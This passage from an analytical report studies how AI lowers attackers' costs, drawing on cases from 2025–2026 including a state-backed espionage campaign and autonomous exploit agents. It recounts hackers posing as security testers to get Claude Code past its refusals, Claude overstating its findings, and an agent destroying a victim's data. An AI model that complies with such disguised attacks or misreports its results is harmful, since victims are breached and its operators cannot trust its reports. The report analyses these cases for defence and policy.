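All these cases were detected, and states have more reason than criminals to avoid detection. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 but think the true number is higher, because defenders can see little of what happens on those devices. They attribute the fall in browser zero-days partly to better protection and partly to attackers becoming harder to observe. Black Lotus Labs couldn't always tell whether Volt Typhoon had used a known or unknown flaw.

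Undetected operations affect any estimate of how often states use zero-days. Researchers linked Volt Typhoon to more zero-days as they learned more about it, and there may be others they haven't found. The record also can't show that a network without known flaws is safe from a state, because investigators are most likely to miss successful intrusions into such networks. The finding that old flaws were enough to get into telephone companies still holds, because those intrusions happened regardless of how many others went undetected.

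Some evidence doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack. Joyce knew what his own unit did, although he was free to describe it selectively. Lumen carries a large share of internet traffic, so its researchers could follow Volt Typhoon's relay devices from outside the victims' networks. Over three years they warned hundreds of victims, many of whom presumably didn't know they had been hacked. But the researchers could follow the group because it attacked so many targets through the same kind of relay network. A state that used an exploit once against a single target would have left them much less to find.

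## Attackers who use AI: what they have done so far

AI lowers the price of skilled work, which is a large part of c in the attacker's calculation, pV − c − dL. Even if AI makes old and new methods cheaper by the same percentage, attackers' preferences may change, because the most expensive method saves the most money. The table applies a 99 percent cut to the costs in the first section's example of a ransomware gang and leaves everything else unchanged.

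| Route | Cost before | Expected profit before | Cost after | Expected profit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought password | $1,000 | $139,000 | $10 | $139,990 |
| N-day exploit | $20,000 | $135,000 | $200 | $154,800 |
| New zero-day | $1,000,000 | −$554,000 | $10,000 | $436,000 |

A cut of just over 70 percent would be enough to make the zero-day the gang's best route. Attackers seem to have used AI mostly for old methods up to early 2026, but some cases from later that year look different.

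### What 793 attackers asked Claude to do

For its 2026 report, Verizon studied Anthropic's records of 793 actors whom the company sanctioned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, matched each actor's requests to techniques in ATT&CK, counting both requests for code and cases in which Claude carried out the technique itself. The median actor sought help with about 15 techniques. A few sought help with 40 or 50, in campaigns that ran over many sessions and covered the whole attack.

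Verizon wanted to know whether AI was leading attackers to unusual techniques. It judged a technique's rarity by how many malicious programs and hacking tools MITRE lists as using it, and considered techniques with fewer tools rarer. For example, if an attacker asked an AI about three techniques with 90, 40 and 1 known tools, the median would be 40 tools, and only the technique with 1 tool would count as rare.

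The median observation among the 9,897 in the real data involved a technique with 55 known tools. Fewer than 2.5 percent involved a technique with one known tool or none. The techniques with the most tools included basic tasks such as disguising files and deleting traces, while the unusual requests included malware that loads before the operating system does.

Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. That is probably right for the typical user, but the study could hardly have revealed a new technique. As Verizon points out, Anthropic sorted everything into ATT&CK, a catalog of known techniques, so "rare" can only mean uncommon within that catalog. A request for a technique that ATT&CK lacks would end up in the nearest existing category or drop out of the data.

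The measure can't detect new flaws either. ATT&CK treats breaking in through internet-facing software as one technique, which many tools use, so an attacker who got Claude to find ten zero-days in web servers would still look conventional.

The totals are also weak evidence about the most capable attackers. Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of the actors, at most seven, as high or critical risk, based on signals such as technical sophistication and how often its detectors had flagged them. Even if each of the seven had used 50 techniques, they would account for only 350 of the 9,897 observations. The most careful attackers may be missing from the data, because they can run a freely available model on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them.

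Some observations may be missing from Verizon's chart too. With a median of 15 techniques and a few actors near 50, 793 actors should produce about 12,000 observations or more. If the roughly 2,000 missing observations were all of techniques for which MITRE lists no tool, rare techniques would make up nearly a fifth of the total. Most of these would probably be mundane, though, such as looking up a company's employees, which doesn't require malware.

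Among attackers' requests to AI for help getting into a network, 44 percent concerned phishing and 32 percent concerned exploiting vulnerabilities. But the share of breaches that begin with phishing has barely changed for years, so Verizon suspects AI hasn't made phishing more successful against organizations. AI could also have improved phishing while better email filters kept that share from rising.

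Attackers can do a lot of damage even when AI only helps them with familiar methods. CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses presents the case as an example of what even unsophisticated attackers can now do at scale.

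### An espionage campaign with few people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which the attackers went much further than asking AI for advice. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. They targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

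The hackers chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because each job looked legitimate by itself and the hackers posed as security testers, Claude did work that its training should have made it refuse. The hackers approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

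Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work unaided. Its report gives typical times for two stages.

| Stage | Time the AI worked | Time a person spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Even at the upper end of these ranges, one person could have supervised both stages against all 30 targets in 15 hours. Herley's targeted attacker had trouble making money because every victim took a person's time. AI saves much of that time without any new method of attack.

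The hackers used old methods. They relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware themselves. They spent most of their development effort connecting these tools to Claude. Claude found vulnerabilities in the targets' systems and wrote exploits for them, but the flaw in Anthropic's worked example was of a well-known type, and Anthropic doesn't call it a zero-day. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems, as Salt Typhoon's hackers had done by more ordinary means. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK.

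The organization and speed of the work had changed. Claude ran intrusions against several targets in parallel, kept separate notes on each for days, and made several requests per second at peak times. A state could have done this before by hiring more people, so the campaign is better evidence of cheaper labor than of new capabilities. Verizon's study period includes September 2025, and if the group was among the 793 actors, its techniques would have looked quite ordinary in the rarity chart.

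Claude often overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. If "a handful" means five, the hackers succeeded against about 17 percent of their targets. It is hard to judge that rate without knowing how a human team would have done against the same organizations.

Using a commercial model raises d, the attacker's chance of detection, whatever the victim's defences are like, because the company running the model can also notice the attack. Anthropic noticed the hackers' activity on its own service, banned the accounts and notified affected organizations. The evidence of AI involvement is very strong, since Anthropic could read the hackers' requests. But the 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate from records that outsiders can't examine.

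### A zero-day that needed a stolen password

Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by the time it was published. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI, the first such exploit it had identified. According to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, other attackers had probably done the same earlier.

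The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Prominent criminals had teamed up and planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google thinks this may have stopped the campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered it. The case shows what criminals were willing to develop, but not whether it would have made money.

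The flaw was the only new element. Criminals have long looked for ways around two-factor authentication, and mass extortion is an old goal. The exploit also required a valid username and password, so attackers would still have depended on the cheapest known route, logging in with valid credentials. The exploit would have made that route work again against victims who had added a second login step.

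In the first section's example, the gang lost only $4,000 per victim when multi-factor authentication made it switch from passwords to an n-day. An exploit that made the password work again would be worth using if it cost less than $4,000 per victim. If the exploit cost $100,000 in total, the gang would need more than 25 victims to justify the expense.

Pretexting was a cheaper way around the second login step, but a caller has to deceive help desks one at a time. The exploit could have worked wherever the criminals had a password. Their planned mass campaign also fits the economics of zero-days. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist says that rapid deployment is criminals' best option with a zero-day, because they have to reveal themselves to extort anyone.

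Google inferred from the exploit's code that AI was involved. The script contained many tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score, and its layout resembled a textbook example. Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini.

The style of the script is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw. The programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own login rules. Automated tools that look for crashes tend to miss such mistakes, while a model can compare what the code does with what the programmer apparently intended. This makes discovery by AI plausible, although human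 researchers find logical mistakes too.

### Turning patches into exploits

In November 2026, Google reported on a framework of AI agents that wrote exploits and launched them without human involvement. The framework was called exploit_agent (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It worked from published patches, so the flaws it exploited were n-days (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

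People have long studied patches to write exploits, and worms such as Conficker already spread without anyone directing each step. But somebody had to write Conficker's exploit before releasing it, whereas the AI framework wrote its own. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) likewise describes the framework as exploiting patched flaws without human input.

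These attackers took a known route and made it cheaper, as the cost-minimizing account would lead us to expect. The effect on defenders could still be large, because the cost of writing exploits made Allodi and colleagues' attackers so slow to adopt new ones. In the earlier example of their model, each newly reachable machine was worth $1, so a $40,000 exploit paid for itself only if it reached more than 40,000 machines that the old exploit couldn't. For a $100 exploit, the threshold would be 100 machines. Criminals might then attack flaws in little-used products, which defenders have been able to leave for later because nobody exploited them.

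State groups have been doing similar work. In its May report, Google said the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

Faster exploit development also leaves defenders less time to patch. If a framework can turn a patch into an exploit in a day, most machines will still be vulnerable when the exploit is ready, because organizations rarely patch that fast. CISA's three-day deadline would come too late for some of those machines.

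The attackers worked faster but were easier to notice, because the tools leave noisy forensic traces, according to Otto. For the ransomware gang in the first section's example, cutting the cost of an n-day exploit from $20,000 to $100 saves $19,900. Getting caught costs the gang $200,000, so it comes out ahead if the chance of detection rises by less than about 10 percentage points. A spy agency that would lose $5 million if caught could tolerate a rise of only 0.4 points. Noisy agents therefore suit criminals much better than they suit a group like Volt Typhoon.

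Those traces presumably also gave investigators more evidence than the style of a single script. Still, Google has a commercial interest in the subject. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings alongside a Google product for defending against such attacks. "First" is also hard to establish, since other attackers were already using AI agents with very little supervision.

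### A new flaw in eleven minutes

One of those attackers left the control panel of an AI hacking system on the internet without a password, and Amazon's investigators found it on 10 September 2026. The system was Cairn, an open-source framework that takes a target and a goal in plain language and directs several AI agents towards that goal. The operator had given it the addresses of university servers in East Asia and asked for the ability to run commands on them. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes what the agents did next.

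Attackers who use AI have tried familiar methods. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, which included trying to exploit Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021. Another failed after more than six hours of testing over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. The only attempt that worked used a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to mark up medical scans.

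According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents took about 11 minutes to map the program and start writing files to the server. Full control came in a later session. Amazon believes the operator used the same flaw against a second university but has not confirmed it.

The attack used a new flaw of a familiar type in MONAI Label, which didn't check where it was saving uploaded files, so an outsider could place them outside the intended folder. Attackers have long broken in through exposed servers and tried to take control of them, so Verizon's measure would have counted the whole attack as conventional.

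This case has the best evidence of AI involvement in the group. The panel contained the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' work, so Amazon could see that the operator had set the goal and the agents had chosen the methods. Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it in vulnerability databases. It is less sure about the operator. Chinese-language prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets suggest a link to China, but Amazon has not connected the operator to a government.

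In the logs, the agents tried known routes, which failed, and a zero-day, which worked. The order of these attempts is unclear, and some may have been against different servers, so this doesn't prove that the agents turned to the zero-day because the known routes had failed. But it does show that an attacker can still get in when known routes fail. The gang in the first section's example stopped at that point because a zero-day was too expensive, but 11 minutes of an AI model's time costs very little.

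MONAI Label was an easy target, however. Its newest release was version 0.8.5, from 2024, and it runs without a login by default. Probably few people had searched it for flaws, and there is no reason to think the same agents could have broken into an up-to-date iPhone. The case suggests that zero-days in obscure software have become very cheap, but it is weak evidence about the most expensive ones. Defenders, though, have also been using AI to find flaws in more widely used code.

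The universities could also have prevented this attack without knowing about the flaw by taking either of two standard precautions: turning on the login or blocking outside access to the server. A list of known vulnerabilities would not have helped in time. CISA had listed the flaw by 24 November, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, but that was more than two months after Amazon found the panel. As of 21 November, MONAI Label's maintainers had corrected the source code but had not released a fixed version for users to install.

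The agents' persistence was perhaps more remarkable than their speed. In the 16-hour attempt, they averaged one action every six and a half minutes. A person could match that pace for a while, but would have been more likely to give up. If a few more dollars will keep agents trying, closing the easiest routes may no longer be enough to make an attacker move on to someone else.

### Twenty-five dollars a target

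A criminal campaign against online retailers gives a better idea of the costs. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) reconstructed the campaign for the company Gambit Security from the operator's server. The operator used Cairn and two other open-source systems and launched 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September 2026, compromising at least 27 companies to some degree. Across the campaign, the operator took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and planted card-stealing code on the websites of five.

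The 101 completed scans in the operator's records cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. Sela estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over about seven weeks. Even if all $18,000 had gone on the 27 companies compromised in that one week, the cost would have been about $670 per company. The true figure is lower because the campaign compromised other companies too. Selling the stolen card records for 3 cents each would cover the entire bill for the models.

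These figures leave out the operator's time. The operator typed 1,951 prompts into one of the systems, usually short instructions such as to read a report and begin. At five minutes per prompt, that would be about 160 hours of work, so the campaign cost somewhat more than the model fees alone. The victim count relies partly on the agents' own claims, which Sela could check in many cases but not all. Claude's false reports in the espionage campaign are a reason for some caution about that count.

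Herley argued that attackers can't afford to look for each person's weakest link. That argument now looks much weaker for companies. If a search costs $25 and about a quarter of the targets are breached, an attacker needs only about $100 from each victim to cover the searches. Most individuals are probably still protected, since few have $100 that a criminal could easily extract.

The agents chose their path during each attack, and the paths mostly differed from one victim to the next. One path began with SQL injection in a login form, a type of flaw as old as those Clop exploited, and continued through a chain of weak settings. A flaw in one retailer's own website normally gets no CVE, because nobody else runs that code, so it would never appear in the KEV catalog. In the past, attackers were fairly unlikely to exploit such a flaw unless they took a particular interest in the company. A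 retailer could still find it by testing its site for known types of flaw, perhaps with the same open-source tools the criminal used.

Researchers know about the retail and university attacks in such detail because the operators were careless. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, identified more than 20 exposed Cairn panels that were probably in malicious use. That count excludes operators who put a password on their panels, and they may well be more skilled. The agents can also make mistakes. In one of the retail attacks, an agent that was supposed to clean up its traces destroyed the victim's data, which gained the criminal nothing and made the victim much more likely to notice the attack.

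## Claude Mythos and the falling cost of finding new vulnerabilities

Experts have searched browsers and operating systems for decades, so new flaws in them should cost far more to find than the one in MONAI Label. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of possible flaws in major browsers and operating systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

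Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

### What Glasswing found

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the results in May 2026. The number of fixes comes from The Hacker News (2026) and the rest from Anthropic.

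| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Mythos reported | 23,019 |
| Those that Mythos rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical ones that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked ones that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked ones that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Findings that projects had fixed | 97 |

About 91 percent of the checked findings were real. One was a critical flaw in WolfSSL, an encryption library, that could let an attacker forge certificates and pose as a legitimate service.

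The number of fixes is strikingly low. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Part of the delay occurs because people have to check each finding, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers with little spare time. Anthropic considers how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact.

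That doesn't explain everything, because Garrity counted more than 150 findings that Anthropic hadn't published even though they had passed the deadline in its own disclosure policy. About five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in 113 projects, and even more that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

VulnCheck therefore questioned the share of findings that Anthropic called real, which by then was 91.4 percent. Both sets of numbers could be right, because Anthropic counts flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real, and also duplicates, which give maintainers nothing new to fix. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one of the five findings Mythos reported was a vulnerability. Three were false alarms and one was a harmless bug. Curl is a single project, but its results show how much the success rate can vary.

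### Two searches of Firefox

Early in 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search nearly 6,000 files of code from Mozilla's Firefox browser, and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity.

Mythos then identified 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla figures reported by Pesoli and colleagues. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

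The jump from 22 to 271 isn't a fair measure of how much the model improved. Mozilla ran Mythos inside a system that wrote test cases, tried them on many virtual machines at once, removed duplicates and followed each bug through to release. Mozilla had built this system on its existing fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. A company without such tools would probably get less from the same model.

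Mozilla's engineers also learned from the model's failures. It repeatedly tried to get past Firefox's restrictions through prototype pollution, which means tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. These attempts failed because Mozilla had already frozen the most sensitive templates. Blocking a known technique had protected Firefox against attacks that used flaws nobody had yet found.

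### What a confirmed flaw costs

Pesoli and colleagues propose a simple way to compare such campaigns:

**cost per validated finding = (generation cost + validation cost) / (candidates × share confirmed)**

A candidate is a possible flaw that a model has flagged. Generation cost covers the model and the computers it uses, while validation cost mostly covers the time people spend checking candidates.

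Suppose a company pays $10,000 for 100 candidate vulnerabilities. An expert paid $150 an hour spends two hours checking each one and confirms 20, which adds $30,000. The table shows how two improvements would change the cost.

| Change | Generation | Validation | Confirmed flaws | Cost per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10,000 | $30,000 | 20 | $2,000 |
| The model becomes free | $0 | $30,000 | 20 | $1,500 |
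| 80 percent of candidates are real | $10,000 | $30,000 | 80 | $500 |

A more accurate model cuts the cost of finding a vulnerability by three quarters, compared with a quarter for a free one. Fewer false alarms may therefore matter more than lower model prices.

The published costs of Mythos cover only part of this sum. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833, excluding validation. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

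In the earlier Firefox search, 22 of 112 findings were confirmed, or about 20 percent. Anthropic hasn't published what that search cost. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000 for generation, for illustration, and estimate $5,600 to $56,000 for validation. Together, these come to roughly $480 to $3,450 per confirmed vulnerability.

Unlike attackers, defenders also have to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, and persuade a maintainer to review and release it. An attacker can discard every candidate vulnerability that doesn't quickly lead to a working exploit, and stop after finding one that does. The same model could therefore lower an attacker's costs by a larger share than a defender's.

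### Why exploits cost more than flaws

A candidate flaw, a confirmed flaw and a dependable exploit may all involve the same mistake in a program, but they are worth different amounts because they leave the buyer with more or less work and risk. A candidate may turn out not to be a flaw. A confirmed flaw may still be useless to an attacker who can't reach it or is blocked by other protections. A dependable exploit works on the machines the buyer cares about, ideally without being detected.

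Pesoli and colleagues extend their formula by adding the cost of assessing each flaw's impact and dividing by the number of exploitable flaws. In the example, suppose an expert spends ten hours on each of the 20 confirmed flaws, at a total cost of $30,000, and finds two that an attacker could use. This brings the company's total spending to $70,000, or $35,000 per exploitable flaw. Finding three such flaws for a single attack would cost about $105,000, not including the work of combining them.

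Price also depends on scarcity, legal risk, the availability of cheaper alternatives, and whether the buyer gets exclusive use.

In an experiment, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits for Firefox and got two crude ones. Both worked only in a test version without some of the browser's security features, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

Mythos seems to have narrowed the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But Epoch AI treats finding and exploiting flaws as separate skills, and concludes that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting them.

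A test on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, supports that conclusion. With occasional human hints, Mythos was able to run code of its choice, the highest level in the test, on 21 of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*. The test covered only V8, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could take over a computer through Chrome.

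### A Chrome exploit in six days

In August 2026, the security company XBOW directed agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that anyone could use, and in six days built a full exploit chain for taking over a Windows computer through Chrome. The user only had to load a web page for the attacker's code to run on the computer.

The chain used three previously unknown flaws. The first gave the attacker control of memory inside V8. The second, in the code that displays animated images, let the attacker get past V8's own sandbox. The third, in the program that handles Chrome's crashes, let the attacker's code run outside the browser's main sandbox. Chaining several flaws to escape a browser's sandboxes is an old technique.

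XBOW's researchers still did a good deal of the work. They chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which parts to combine, while the agents searched the code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploit. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first Chrome chain took two months.

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) puts the model charges at roughly $40,000. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a team of four would previously have needed six to nine months. If each researcher costs $20,000 a month, the older method costs $480,000 to $720,000, while the six-day chain costs about $45,000, including about a week of one researcher's time.

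That comparison leaves out the cost of preparation. If four people worked full time for two months on the first chain, their labor would add $160,000 and reduce the saving from more than 90 percent to between 57 and 72 percent. That is still close to the saving of just over 70 percent that would make a zero-day the best route for the ransomware gang in the first section's example. XBOW also wouldn't have to pay for all that preparation again to build another chain.

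Another AI-assisted project took longer. *Journey to Root, Episode I*, by the security company Calif, describes a five-flaw Chrome exploit chain that took three months of part-time work. Calif found the first flaw in March 2026 but didn't have a reliable exploit until early June.

### What the $250,000 measures

The $250,000 in headlines about XBOW's exploit was the reward Google paid for the report, the most it offers for a single one. Google would have paid the same if the work had taken nine months, so the figure doesn't measure what the exploit chain cost to build. It also isn't what a spy agency would pay for the chain.

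| Item | Amount | What the amount measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One finding from the Mythos campaign | At most $417–$833 | Model costs, without validation |
| One crude Firefox exploit | About $2,000 | Model costs, with some protections removed |
| XBOW's Chrome chain | About $40,000 | Model charges for six days |
| Google's top Chrome reward | $250,000 | Payment for reporting a chain so that Google can fix it |
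| Crowdfense's 2024 offer for Chrome | Up to $3 million | Payment for an exclusive, working exploit |

XBOW made about $210,000 over those six days, before salaries. A margin like that should attract more researchers, who would find and report more flaws, and rewards might eventually fall. Google did cut some Chrome rewards in 2026. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by October the company was raising some of them again and quadrupling the base rate for memory-safety flaws. The reversal suggests that good reports on difficult flaws are still scarce, even though simple ones have become common.

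The widest gap between cost and price involves WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run commands on a WordPress server without logging in. The work took just over ten hours and cost about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. The attack began with SQL injection, an old type of flaw that Clop also exploited in MOVEit.

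Like the $50 figure for OpenBSD, the $25 covers only the run that worked and leaves out any failed runs. But even if 99 similar runs had failed, the total would have been $2,500, or half a percent of the brokers' price. Brokers may cut their offers once they learn how cheap such exploits have become.

### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Exploitation records show no clear sign yet that cheap discovery is transforming attacks. Garrity combined his own list of flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding with a list of AI-found flaws from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent, compared with the 1.4 percent he gives for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year.

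The two rates are calculated differently. For the general rate, Garrity divided the 495 flaws that attackers first exploited in that half-year, some of them years old, by the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the same period. The AI rate follows a fixed group of flaws, most of them presumably recent. Attackers exploited only about 200 of the 35,000 new CVEs, or 0.6 percent, within a month of publication, so they may exploit AI-found flaws up to twice as often as other new ones. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate for AI-found flaws could easily be anywhere between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent.

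Garrity found that 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 Glasswing findings had led to published CVEs, and that attackers had exploited one of those. At the general exploitation rate for published CVEs, we would expect about two, so the low count mostly reflects how few findings had become public. It doesn't show that Glasswing's flaws are less attractive to attackers.

Garrity's data may also cover too short a period to show how Mythos affects exploitation. Anthropic announced the model only 84 days before the half-year ended. The median delay before known exploitation is 80 days, and most of the CVEs that resulted from Mythos presumably came out well after the announcement. Garrity says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure. His data end before the WordPress and Chrome exploits, which researchers built with a public model.

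### Google's count of disclosures and attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) extends the data to August. The Record reports that monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 of the year's new vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

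*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) puts the share of vulnerabilities exploited at 0.23 percent, or one in 431. This is far below VulnCheck's 1.4 percent, mainly because Google's list of exploited flaws is shorter and leaves out those disclosed in earlier years.

Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to n-days. Its monthly averages support this, but only narrowly.

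| Exploited vulnerabilities per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days, by subtraction | 2.6 | 6.6 |

N-days account for about four of the seven additional vulnerabilities a month, and zero-days for the other three. This split is approximate because Google published the zero-day averages as whole numbers. Zero-days remain the larger group, though their share would be smaller if the count included old n-days. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches than to search for new flaws.

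The types of vulnerability have also changed. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the others. Google rated 58 percent of the suspected AI discoveries medium risk and 39 percent low risk, compared with 28 percent medium and 69 percent low for the others.

By these figures, about 3 percent of the vulnerabilities in both groups were above medium risk. AI seems to find fewer trivial flaws, but not a larger share of the most dangerous ones. Those matter most because 75 of the 141 exploited vulnerabilities were high risk. Google thinks the difference is largely due to researchers' choice of targets, since they tend to point their agents at exposed systems and the code that controls access.

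Its data on AI discovery are incomplete because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. Those unrecorded cases may be the best ones for defenders, because the company can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

### The flaws that attackers keep

Garrity concludes that giving defenders access to the best models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. In this view, attackers have little use for new flaws while so many old ones remain open, and every flaw a defender fixes leaves attackers one fewer to find. The data so far fit this view fairly well. Disclosures have grown much faster than exploitation, and attackers have ignored nearly all the flaws that AI is known to have found.

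However, Garrity's 1,061 flaws include only those that somebody reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps it secret, and if investigators later discover the attack, the record usually won't show that AI was involved. The 1.3 percent therefore measures how often attackers use defenders' discoveries, not how many flaws attackers have found themselves. The rise from 8 to 11 zero-days a month may include some flaws that attackers found with AI, although better detection could also explain it.

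The two kinds of discovery can coexist, as they did in Chrome. On 3 September 2026, Google released a fix for XBOW's V8 flaw. According to *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw* (Constantin, 2026), Google also patched another V8 flaw that day, the sixth Chrome zero-day of the year that attackers were already exploiting. XBOW and Google's other researchers had not found that flaw in time.

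Defenders' discoveries hurt attackers more when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a browser has 1,000 flaws that defenders haven't found, attackers know five of them, and defenders then find and fix 271. If both sides find flaws at random, the attackers have a 79 percent chance of losing at least one, but they keep three or four on average. An exploit chain that needs three particular flaws has only a 39 percent chance of surviving. XBOW had this problem when Google already knew about one of its flaws, and it survived because it had prepared a replacement.

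Attackers and defenders would find more of the same vulnerabilities if they used similar models, which probably detect similar mistakes. That would favor defenders who search first, but it would help much less against a state whose experts search where the models don't.

Attackers can also learn from each fix where the flaw was. An AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which was disclosed in February 2026. Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within seven. Hacktron also had Claude Opus study the record of a Chrome patch, and after a day it had a working way to read and corrupt the browser's memory. After the WordPress fix came out, Searchlight Cyber withheld the details over a weekend to give people time to update, but Calif and Hacktron each worked out the full attack in the meantime.

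Finding and fixing a flaw can therefore cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Let q be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, and H₀ the harm they would then have done with it as a zero-day. Let r be the chance that they exploit it after the fix, and H₁ the harm they do to people who haven't installed the patch. Fixing the flaw reduces expected harm when

**q > r × H₁/H₀**

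With r at 1.3 percent and equal harm in both cases, fixing is worthwhile if q, the share of these flaws that attackers would have found, is above about 1.3 percent. If an n-day does ten times as much harm as a zero-day, because many more attackers can use it, the threshold rises to 13 percent. Cheaper discovery strengthens the case for fixing by raising q, while cheaper exploits weaken it by raising r.

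The outcome also depends on how quickly patches reach users. Chrome downloads its own updates, and users only have to restart it, so H₁ should be fairly small. Many routers never receive an update, and announcing a flaw in those routers may help attackers more than it helps their owners.

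## Would a superhuman agent face the same incentives?

The criminals who used AI in 2026 sometimes spent only a few dollars per target, but they still wanted money and risked arrest. A superhuman agent, one far better than the best human hackers at every stage of an attack, might have different goals and face different risks. Its incentives would depend largely on whether people direct it or it pursues a goal of its own.

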